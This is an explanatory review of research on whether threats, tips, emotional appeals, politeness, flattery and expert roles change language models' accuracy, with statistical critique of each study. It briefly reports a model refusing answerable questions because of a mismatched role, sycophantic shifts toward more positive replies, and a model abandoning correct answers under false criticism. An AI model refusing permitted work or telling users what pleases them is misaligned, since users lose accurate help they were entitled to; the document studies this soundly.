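In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an interviewer that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and mentioned physical violence (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*). He was replying to the interviewer's remark that getting "sassy" with Google's Gemini seemed to work. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* takes its title from the threat he gave as an example.

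Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, cite Brin's remark among the popular claims they set out to test. They compared the plain question with eight additions:

- a statement that the question is very important to the user's career
- a threat to kick a puppy if the answer is wrong
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report the model to HR
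- a tip of $1,000 for a correct answer
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- an email saying that the model will be shut down and replaced unless it answers correctly in all 100 trials
- a story in which the model is an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor was killed for not checking their work, and who will earn $1 billion for doing the task well

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times in each condition, at temperature 1, so repeats could differ.

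Meincke and colleagues compared eight additions with the plain question on five models and two question sets, making 80 comparisons. They found 15 significant differences, 5 on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about four, so some of the effects are probably real. Fourteen of the 15 involved the two Gemini models and one involved o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed none. The differences on GPQA were mostly small. For example, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.5.

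On MMLU-Pro, the email sharply lowered the scores of both Gemini models because they often responded to it instead of answering the question. A threat can therefore reduce accuracy by giving the model something else to respond to.

The largest gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points. That is too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't show that emotion helped, because the story also includes an expert role, an offer of money and an instruction to complete the task fully without extraneous changes. Any of these could have caused the gain. There was no comparable gain on GPQA or for the other models, and Meincke and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of one model.

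### Large swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues found much larger differences on individual questions. On GPQA, an added sentence raised accuracy on one question by 36 points and lowered it on another by 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest rise was 28 points and the largest fall was 35. They conclude that the additions affect accuracy on individual questions, but unpredictably.

Chance could produce swings of this size. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the prompt says. Over 25 attempts with one prompt and 25 with another, the standard error of the difference is

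√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.14

or 14 points. A rise of 36 points or more would occur about 0.8% of the time. If 20 of the 198 GPQA questions were coin flips of this kind for a given model, the eight additions would give 160 comparisons, and on average about one would show such a rise. The extremes alone therefore don't establish that the threats or tips changed anything.

The same team's earlier comparison of "Please" with "I order" found larger gaps with more attempts per question, so it is stronger evidence that wording can matter for a single question.

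### Encouragement, discouragement and rated quality

Threats and rewards might still improve qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put ten motivating or demotivating statements before about 1,300 tasks, including programming, summarizing and creative writing. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A language model then rated each reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as completeness, attention to detail and apparent effort.

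The motivating statements, which included a $1,000 reward, punishment, guilt and encouragement, had mixed effects that varied by model. Where they helped, they raised the effort rating more than overall quality. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of earning it for every model except Llama. The threat also made replies longer, and a judge may mistake length for effort.

Discouragement had a more consistent effect. Ratings for quality and effort fell across the models when the prompt included a statement that the task was probably too difficult, that the model's effort would make no real difference and that there was "no point in trying hard". NegativePrompt reported gains from belittling sentences, but those sentences didn't describe effort as pointless. A model that writes a shorter, poorer reply after being told that effort is pointless may simply be following what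 looks like an instruction.

### An abstract that goes further than its results

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) says in its results section that the use of emotional prompts to improve factual accuracy "remains uncertain", although its abstract reports that "positive emotional stimuli lead to more accurate and less toxic results".

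Researchers tested GPT-4o mini with messages expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. People wrote 17 of the messages, and GPT-4o mini wrote another 415 based on those examples. The factual questions came from SycophancyEval, a set of tests for excessive agreement with users. In some questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by saying they thought the missing element in sodium bicarbonate was nitrogen but weren't sure.

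| Message | Written by | Without message | With message | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | People | 91.0% | 92.6% | +1.6 |
| Joy | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 90.8% | +0.8 |
| Encouragement | People | 91.0% | 93.0% | +2.0 |
| Encouragement | GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 89.5% | +0.5 |
| Anger | People | 92.0% | 91.9% | −0.1 |
| Anger | GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 92.9% | −0.1 |
| Insecurity | People | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.0 |
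| Insecurity | GPT-4o mini | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.0 |

The positive messages did better than the negative ones, and the abstract bases its claim on this pattern. But the scores without any message range from 89% to 93%, a spread twice as large as the largest gain. Emotion can't explain that spread, which may come from different samples of questions or from differences between runs. Patel and colleagues interpret the drop of a tenth of a point with angry messages as the model sacrificing accuracy to please a frustrated user, but the change is too small to support an explanation.

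The study included no significance tests, and the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote most of the messages, answered the questions and judged the replies. Patel and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the work as exploratory. Only the uncertain conclusion in the results section fits their data.

The paper's finding on sycophancy is also weaker than its abstract suggests. GPT-4o mini compared pairs of its own replies to arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, and chose the more positive one. Machine-written messages of joy and encouragement led to more positive replies in all three areas. The effect was strongest for encouragement before mathematical solutions, where the model judged the reply to the emotional version more positive 73% of the time. Messages written by people led to less positive replies to poems. A more positive reply may be sycophantic, or it may state the same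 judgement more warmly.

### Why hindsight always finds a gain

An average effect near zero can result from real gains on some questions and equal losses on others. Emotional prompts might still be useful if a user could match the right emotion to each question. But choosing the best emotion for each question after seeing the answers also inflates results.

Suppose a model answers the same five questions six times, each time with a different emotional sentence in the prompt. It knows the answers to questions 1 and 2, can't answer question 3, and is equally likely to be right or wrong on questions 4 and 5, whatever the emotion.

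| Question | Happiness | Surprise | Fear | Sadness | Disgust | Anger | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
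| Score | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

Every emotion scores 60%, but picking the best one for each question, with happiness for question 4 and fear for question 5, gives 80%. If the researcher ran the test again with those choices, the model would still have only a 50% chance of answering each of those two questions correctly, and its expected score would be 60%.

Picking the best of six emotions for each question in hindsight can never score below using any single emotion, because one right answer in six is enough. If a question has probability p of a right answer under every emotion, the chance of at least one right answer in six attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁶, which is 98% when p is 0.5. If 10 questions in a set of 100 have a p of 0.5, picking in hindsight adds nearly 5 points to the score, more than most of the average effects in the tests above.

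In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, eleven wordings of each request and measured how often a judge preferred their replies to GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-Chat averaged 29% across the wordings but scored 55% when only the best wording of each request was counted. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between wordings, but a user who doesn't know the best wording in advance can't get the higher score.

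### How EmotionRL chooses an emotion

Meincke and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to predict which questions will benefit from which prompt, though they didn't train a program to make such predictions. Zhao and colleagues trained a system, EmotionRL, that chooses from the same six emotions for each question. They argue that emotional prompting works better when the emotion depends on the question. Other researchers had already built systems that choose a prompt for each question. *Contexting as Recommendation* (2026) describes several, including one that learns from past results to score candidate prompts.

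1. For every training question, the researchers ask the language model six times, once with each emotion, and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. They convert the six marks into target weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for the emotions that led to right answers.
3. A separate program turns the text of the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. A small neural network learns to predict the target weights from those numbers. The language model itself does not change.
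5. For a new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once with that emotion's sentence in front.

With the setting that Zhao and colleagues used, the target weight for emotion k simplifies to

w(k) = exp(r(k)) / Σ exp(r(j))

where r(k) is the mark for emotion k and the sum runs over all six emotions. If only fear led to a right answer, its weight is 2.72/(2.72 + 5), or 0.35, and each of the others gets 0.13. If all six answers were right, or all six wrong, every emotion gets one sixth. The network can therefore learn which emotion to prefer only from questions where the marks differ. On GSM8K, where the models score about 95% with any emotion, there can't be many of these.

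Zhao and colleagues trained the network on the official training questions of GSM8K, OpenBookQA, SocialIQA, MedQA and BoolQ, then tested it on other questions from the same sets. EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five sets, and removed the average losses that fixed emotions caused on several. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and call EmotionRL the clearest evidence that the differences between questions are "not merely noise".

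Testing on new questions is a strength because it rules out the kind of hindsight shown in the table. But the comparisons don't show that the network learned to match emotions to questions.

### Telling prediction from chance

Zhao and colleagues compared EmotionRL with the plain question and with the average of the six fixed emotions. That average is also the expected score from picking an emotion at random, so EmotionRL seems to do at least as well as random choice. Using the same emotion for every question could also achieve this. Suppose the six emotions change accuracy by +1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −4 points, an average of −1. Always using the first emotion would beat the average by 2 points and the plain question by 1.

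EmotionRL therefore still needs to be compared with the single emotion that works best on the training questions, with both tested on the same new questions. If EmotionRL does no better, it has learned only which emotion suits the question set or the model. EmotionRL also always adds a sentence, but the network should have the option of adding none, which would often be the sensible choice.

Another check would be to shuffle the training data by assigning each row of six marks to a randomly chosen question, then train the network again. Each emotion would keep its overall success rate, but the link between a question's content and its best emotion would be gone. Repeating this a hundred times would show how well the method does without that link. If the original EmotionRL beat nearly all the shuffled versions, the content of the questions would be helping it choose an emotion.

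Repeated answers to each wording are needed to find out whether the wording has any effect to predict. Romanou and colleagues note that a single answer per wording mixes the effect of the wording with run-to-run variation. Judged from single answers, questions 4 and 5 in the table would look highly sensitive to emotion, even though all their variation comes from chance.

Temperature 0 doesn't fully solve this problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's success rate on software tasks ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten identical runs at temperature 0. Those tasks take many steps, so small differences can grow, and the variation on short questions is probably smaller. A direct test would collect 20 answers to each question with each emotion, use ten to choose the best emotion for that question, and measure that emotion's accuracy on the other ten. The second ten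 should still show a gain only if the emotion really suits the question.

The scoring could also create a false pattern. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which often rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. EmotionRL learns from automatic scores, so it might learn which sentence leads to a reply the scoring program can read.

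Even a real pattern might apply to only one model. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven wordings of each request for each of seven models and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24, which they call weak agreement. Random rankings would average about 0.14, so the models agreed little more than they would by chance. Neither the text's predictability to the model nor the model's internal activity reliably identified the worst-performing wording. The study tested paraphrases rather than emotional sentences, but its results suggest that anyone using a system like EmotionRL might have to retrain it for every new model.

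Finally, a version of EmotionRL that chose among six neutral remarks would test whether emotion matters. If it gained just as much, the benefit would come from varying the prompt rather than from its emotional wording.

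## Politeness, rudeness and praise for the model

One team reported in 2024 that rude prompts often make language models less accurate, but another reported in 2025 that they make GPT-4o more accurate. The two teams used different models and insults, and the second used only 50 questions. Polite and rude prompts also often differ in how strictly they require a brief answer, which can affect accuracy regardless of tone.

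### Rude prompts and older models

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote eight versions of the same request and asked native speakers to rank them by politeness. They then tested each version on 5,700 MMLU questions, placing it before the question. The table lists the scores in English from the politest version (8) to the rudest (1), along with any wording in each version about giving reasons.

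| Level | Wording about reasons | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "you don't need to provide any reasons" | 60.0% | 75.8% | 55.1% |
| 7 | "you don't have to provide any reasons" | 58.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% |
| 6 | "No need for any reasons" | 58.0% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| 5 | "without reasons" | 58.1% | 78.2% | 50.8% |
| 4 | "Do not give reasons" | 57.9% | 79.1% | 51.7% |
| 3 | "You cannot give any reasons" | 59.4% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
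| 2 | "Never give reasons" | 57.1% | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 1 | a threat in case "I see any reasons" | 51.9% | 76.5% | 28.4% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B did worst with the rudest prompt, which also called the model a "scum bag". GPT-4's scores did not rise or fall steadily with politeness. It scored slightly higher with the rudest prompt than with the politest, and it did best at level 4 and worst at level 3. The 5-point gap between those two levels is too large to be sampling error on 5,700 questions, so the wording did affect accuracy. The level 3 prompt also told the model to "follow the order", an odd phrase that may have lowered its score.

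Llama's sharp drop in score at level 1 may partly reflect refusals rather than wrong answers. In a separate test of social bias, the chat version tended to refuse to answer the rudest prompts, and it may have done the same on MMLU. Yin and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, before its training as a chat assistant, and its MMLU score fell only from 54.7% with the politest prompt to 51.2% with the rudest.

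The pattern also changed with the language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest with the second-rudest version (52.0%) and lowest with the rudest (44.8%).

### Two questions out of fifty

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o did better when the user was rude. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and history, and worded each question in five tones. One very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude version began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The rude wording is much milder than the insult and threat in the 2024 study. Every version told the model to reply with only a letter.

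Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 80.8% with very polite wording and 84.8% with very rude wording. On 50 questions, that is an average of 40.4 right answers compared with 42.4, a gap of two questions. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, so errors in it on one or two questions could create or hide a gap of this size.

Dobariya and Kumar compared the scores from the ten runs and found the difference highly significant. Repeated runs can show that GPT-4o reliably answers these 50 questions differently when the wording changes, but not that rudeness would help on other questions. If two questions changed from wrong to right and none changed back, the score would rise by 4 points. If we treat the 50 questions as a sample, the standard error of that gain would be 2.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 9.4.

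Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions in February 2026 for a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. The advantage of rudeness had almost disappeared.

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 paper | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between very rude and very polite wording shrank from two questions to a fifth of a question. In the first test, very polite wording did significantly worse than neutral wording (p = 0.002), and in the second it did significantly better (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, or the settings may have differed. Either way, a low p-value from ten runs did not predict the result of the next test.

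### Larger tests

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 MMLU questions in six subjects. For each model and subject, it compared accuracy when the very rude sentence quoted above came before the question with accuracy when the very polite one did, and with accuracy on the plain question. Accuracy was lower with the very rude sentence in 27 of the 36 comparisons, higher in 5 and the same in 4.

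Only three of the 36 differences were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. All three favoured the plain question over the rude one, by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini in philosophy and, for Llama, by 3.2 points in philosophy and 1.9 in law. The count of 27 to 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons are not independent. Each rude score appears in two of them, so a score that is low by chance can count twice.

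Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects largely fade when subjects are combined, but their results for Llama don't fit that summary well. Across 1,015 humanities questions, Llama's accuracy was 1.9 points lower with rude wording than with the plain question (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). This loss is small but better supported than most of the differences in single subjects. Gemini showed no significant difference anywhere, though its intervals are still consistent with rudeness lowering accuracy by up to about 2.5 points on the science questions.

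The second *Mind Your Tone* paper, from May 2026, also reports a larger test. Dobariya and Kumar used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattery and threats to the original five tones. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 60.5% |
| Very polite | 81.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
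| Polite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% |
| Neutral | 81.3% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 70.9% |
| Rude | 81.0% | 79.8% | 90.3% | 72.5% |
| Very rude | 81.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Threatening | 79.3% | 71.2% | 90.7% | 64.2% |

Polite and very polite wording kept accuracy within about 2 points of neutral wording for every model, raising it in some and lowering it in others. Flattery, threats and strong insults caused the large losses, and only in the two smaller models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

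Flash Lite's results also show how a small question set can mislead. On the original 50 questions, it scored 92% with very rude wording and 84% with neutral wording, a difference of four questions. On the 570 questions, it got 22 fewer right with very rude wording than with neutral wording. Its answers never varied between runs, so the researchers had to base their significance tests on questions instead of runs. The Flash Lite losses are therefore better evidence of what would happen on other questions than the run-based results for the other three models.

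Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between fast, careful and defensive ways of working, but they call this speculative. One simpler possibility is that the model replies to a threat instead of answering the question, as Gemini models did with the shutdown email in an earlier test.

Politeness can look more useful when researchers measure something other than accuracy. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 replies from five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts raised a combined quality score by up to 11%, though not for every model or language. The score covers eight qualities, such as clarity, depth and readability, but not whether the answer is correct, so a polite prompt could raise it without making the reply more accurate.

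### Tone or instruction?

The prompts in the 2024 study differed in their instructions as well as their politeness. The politest ones told the model that it did not need to give reasons, while the blunt ones told it not to give any. A model that is allowed to explain its answer may work through the problem first, which often helps. The scoring could also have favoured longer replies, because Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in the reply. Some of the drop in Llama's score, from 55% with the politest prompts to about 50% with the moderately rude ones, could come from the ban on reasons.

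The two later studies that used 50 and 1,446 questions avoided this problem by giving every tone the same instruction about the reply. But they still compared a plain question with one that had an extra sentence in front. One of these sentences, "Do you even know how to solve this?", is itself a question that the model could take literally.

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, the same two researchers (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tried to remove the difference in length by rewriting the seven prefixes, including the neutral one, to be 18 to 25 words long. They also told the same four models to show their reasoning on the same 570 questions. The gap between the best and worst tone shrank from 11.1 points to 0.8 for GPT-5-nano, from 12.5 to 3.0 for Flash Lite, and from 2.1 to 1.2 for GPT-4o, but grew from 1.3 to 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

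The prefixes, their length and the request for reasoning all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them narrowed the gaps. The request for reasoning probably explains much of the narrowing. Flash Lite's score with neutral wording rose by about 17 points, from 70.9% to 88.3%, which is more than any change of tone raised or lowered a score in either test.

The new prefixes still mixed tone with instructions. The rude one included the sentence "Do not waste my time or give any extra text" and a demand for an immediate answer, while the very polite one had no such limit. GPT-4o had its highest score, 89.0%, and its shortest replies with the rude prefix. Flash Lite had its lowest score with that prefix, 85.3%, answering 17 fewer questions correctly than in the neutral condition.

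Kumar and Dobariya looked at 25 questions that Flash Lite got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of them, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On one physics problem, it wrote 435 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the rude prefix and applied a standard formula that didn't fit. After the neutral prefix, it wrote 10,358 tokens and worked out the answer in full. Such mistakes look more like an effect of being told to hurry than of being insulted, but haste can't be the whole explanation, because Flash Lite's replies were longer on average after the rude prefix than after the neutral one.

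Meincke and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of courtesy by comparing "Please" with "I order". GPT-4o passed the same number of questions with each under their strictest standard, which requires a right answer in all 100 attempts. Removing a line about answer format from their standard prompt lowered the share it passed by 8.6 points. Format made no clear difference when a simple majority of right answers was enough, so this result is mainly about consistency. Courtesy made no significant difference to GPT-4o by either standard.

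### Praise for the model

Flattery may have a different effect from polite words like "please". Few controlled tests have examined praise on factual questions, and most of those combine praise with something else. The two tests with 570 questions are the most direct. The flattering prefixes in the May test included "you are never wrong", and the prefix in the July test praised the model's "infinite wisdom". The table shows the change in accuracy compared with neutral wording.

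| Model | May 2026, letter only | July 2026, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −10.4 points | −1.4 points |

Flash Lite answered 59 fewer questions correctly with flattery in the first test and 8 fewer in the second. The loss therefore varies even for one model, but neither test gives much reason to expect a benefit. The flattering prefixes are also far more extravagant than the compliments most people would write.

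Battle and Gollapudi tested milder praise on older models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024). They built 60 system prompts from short phrases, including "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", and tried them on up to 100 GSM8K problems. When the models reasoned step by step, Mistral-7B averaged 40% across the 60 prompts and scored 35% without a system prompt. The corresponding scores were 66% and 63% for Llama-2-70B, and 45% and 47% for Llama-2-13B. When Llama-2-70B answered without reasoning, none of the 60 prompts beat having no system prompt. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". Some of the prompts also assigned an expert role or told the model to think carefully, so the averages don't isolate the effect of praise.

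Thanking the model has been studied even less. The polite prefix in the July test ended with "Thank you for your assistance", but it also included an instruction to read the question carefully. None of the tests described here measured the effect of thanks alone.

Praise given mid-conversation may work differently because it comments on something the model has already written. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, asked people to have GPT-4o write a public statement about a faulty toy and then improve it twice. Some praised the model and told it to be proud, others expressed anger or blame, and a control group stayed neutral. Raters who didn't know which group a statement came from scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with blame and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Only praise and anger differed significantly from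 neutral. Since anger worked nearly as well as praise, kindness can't be the main cause. A public statement has no single correct answer, so the result isn't direct evidence about accuracy.

Approval of a factual answer is pleasant, but it also implies that the answer is correct. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its first answer was right or wrong, regardless of whether it was, and compared both messages with a neutral request to review the answer. Approval raised accuracy by less than one point, though it may separately affect how confident a model says it is. Telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, depending on the stage of training.

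After criticism, the model abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a model starts with 42% of its answers right, abandoning 30% of those lowers its accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and fixing 6% of the wrong ones raises it by 3.5, for a net loss of about 9 points. The researchers conclude that criticism acted as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence about whether it was right.

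## Whether expert roles raise accuracy

Telling a model that it is an expert in a subject rarely makes its factual answers more accurate. In large tests on models from 2024 and 2025, an expert role that matched the question's subject usually left accuracy about the same. Roles that implied ignorance, or expertise in the wrong subject, lowered accuracy for several models.

### A test of 162 roles

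*Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes the first large test of roles on factual questions. The 162 roles consisted of 112 occupations, such as lawyer and dentist, and 50 relationships, such as friend and boss. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the user ("You are talking to a lawyer").

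The first and final versions of the study reached opposite conclusions. In 2023, the researchers tested Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-2-7B and a small version of OPT on 2,457 MMLU questions, and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20%. For the final version, they tested nine models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 2,410 MMLU questions. Most roles made no significant difference compared with asking the question without a role, and some lowered accuracy. The switch to newer models may explain the reversal.

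Matching the role to the subject helped very little. Models given a lawyer role did better on legal questions than models given a doctor role, but across all subjects a matching role beat a non-matching one by 0.4 percentage points, or one more right answer in 250.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for a way to pick the best role for each question. When they chose it in hindsight, accuracy rose well above the plain score. But choosing in hindsight is even more misleading with 162 roles than with the six emotions in the earlier example. If a model had only a 2% chance of answering a question correctly under each role, and its answers were independent, at least one of the 162 answers would still be right 96% of the time.

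The researchers then tried methods that don't depend on knowing the answer, using the largest model in each family:

- the role that did best overall on a separate set of training questions
- the role whose wording was most similar to the question
- a program that identified the question's subject, followed by the best role for that subject
- a program that predicted directly which roles would lead to a right answer

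Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The third method identified the subject correctly 78% of the time, so choosing roles in the wrong field can't be the main reason for its poor results. The EmotionRL test needed comparisons like these, which set each method against a random role and the best single role.

The fourth method made fairly good predictions for Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, scoring 0.71 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores may only reflect easy questions, where nearly every role leads to the right answer and choosing a good role doesn't improve accuracy.

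### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on harder questions, using the GPQA Diamond set and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. They belong to the group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that also tested threats and tips. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

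The expert prompts described the model as a world-class expert in one of eight subjects, including physics and history. The other roles were a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a four-year-old who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA, no expert role significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the role matched the question's subject. The physics expert role did no better on physics questions than the plain prompt. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles did not significantly raise accuracy for five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant drops.

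Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. Five expert roles raised its MMLU-Pro score, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). The story about a mother's cancer treatment also includes an expert role, which could therefore explain much of this model's gain with that story. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit from expert roles.

The other exception is the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA by 9.8 points (2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it could also be chance. Testing six models with at least six roles each gives at least 36 comparisons on GPQA. If these were independent and no role had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about one in six.

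These intervals extend about 6 points either way. If the other intervals are similar, an expert role could have raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points without the study detecting it. The plain condition also used a system prompt, which described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore compared a specific expert role with mild praise of the model's ability.

Low-knowledge roles did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models. In the same article, Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says that roles matter "less today" than people assumed when language models first came out.

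Expert roles in the wrong subject also sometimes lowered accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main problem was that it refused to answer when its role didn't match the question. It did so in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts (42%), usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. If a model normally answers 60% of questions correctly, refusing 42% of questions at random would lower that to 35%.

### Why a role can lower accuracy more easily than raise it

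A role prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training. Calling it a chemist adds no chemistry, but calling it a toddler can stop it from using the chemistry it has. Leaving aside lucky guesses, accuracy is roughly

accuracy = k × u

where k is the share of questions that the model is able to answer and u is the share of those that it gets right with a given prompt. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions and the plain prompt draws out 95% of those answers, for an accuracy of 76%. Even a perfect role, with u at 100%, would add only 4 points. A role that reduced u to 60% would cost 28.

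An expert role has less room to raise accuracy when the plain prompt already works well. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) notes that competent, accurate characters match the default behaviour that developers train into models, which suggests that the plain prompt usually works well. It probably worked less well for GPT-3.5 on the reasoning tasks where role-play prompting led the model to write out its steps.

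Assigning a model a less knowledgeable role doesn't always lower its accuracy. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, and tested them on 1,568 school exam questions at four levels. With only the role in the prompt, overall accuracy stayed within 1 point of the score with no role. Models assigned the role of a young pupil often sounded like one while still solving problems meant for 18-year-olds.

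The researchers then told the models to answer "idk" to any question beyond the role's level. The table gives average accuracy on questions above and within that level.

| Model | Above level, role only | Above level, told to say "idk" | Within level, role only | Within level, told to say "idk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 84.4% | 37.2% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8% | 43.4% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
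| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.1% | 80.2% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Gemma and Qwen held back many answers when told to, but OLMo hardly changed. Gemma also lost answers that its role should have known.

The wording of the roles may explain part of the difference from the Wharton results. The child who mixes things up, like the careless student in the role-play study, is described as making mistakes, whereas "You are a kindergartener" doesn't mention mistakes. But the layperson prompt doesn't mention them either, and it still lowered o4-mini's accuracy, so the model matters as well.

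An unusual role can also lower a score by changing the form of the answer. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a poet, a comedian and a politician. On the AQuA algebra problems, it scored 78.7% with its best expert role, 79.5% as a politician, 76.8% as a comedian and 20.1% as a poet, which is no better than guessing. On TriviaQA, where the answers are short facts, it scored 77.8% as a poet and 77.7% when asked the plain question, so the role evidently hadn't removed the model's knowledge. The scoring program may have misread the poet's AQuA replies, for example by taking the word "A" at the start of a verse as option A.

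Expert roles made little difference on TriviaQA. Compared with the step-by-step instruction alone, the best expert role added 1.0 point for GPT-4.1, 0.1 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because Khan and colleagues reported only the best combination of role and position in the prompt.

### Three requirements for a good role prompt

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked how a role ought to affect a model's answers. They proposed three requirements:

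1. An expert role that matches the task should do at least as well as no role.
2. Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name, should make no difference.
3. Relevant details should have the expected effect, so that a graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling and a specialist does better than a generalist.

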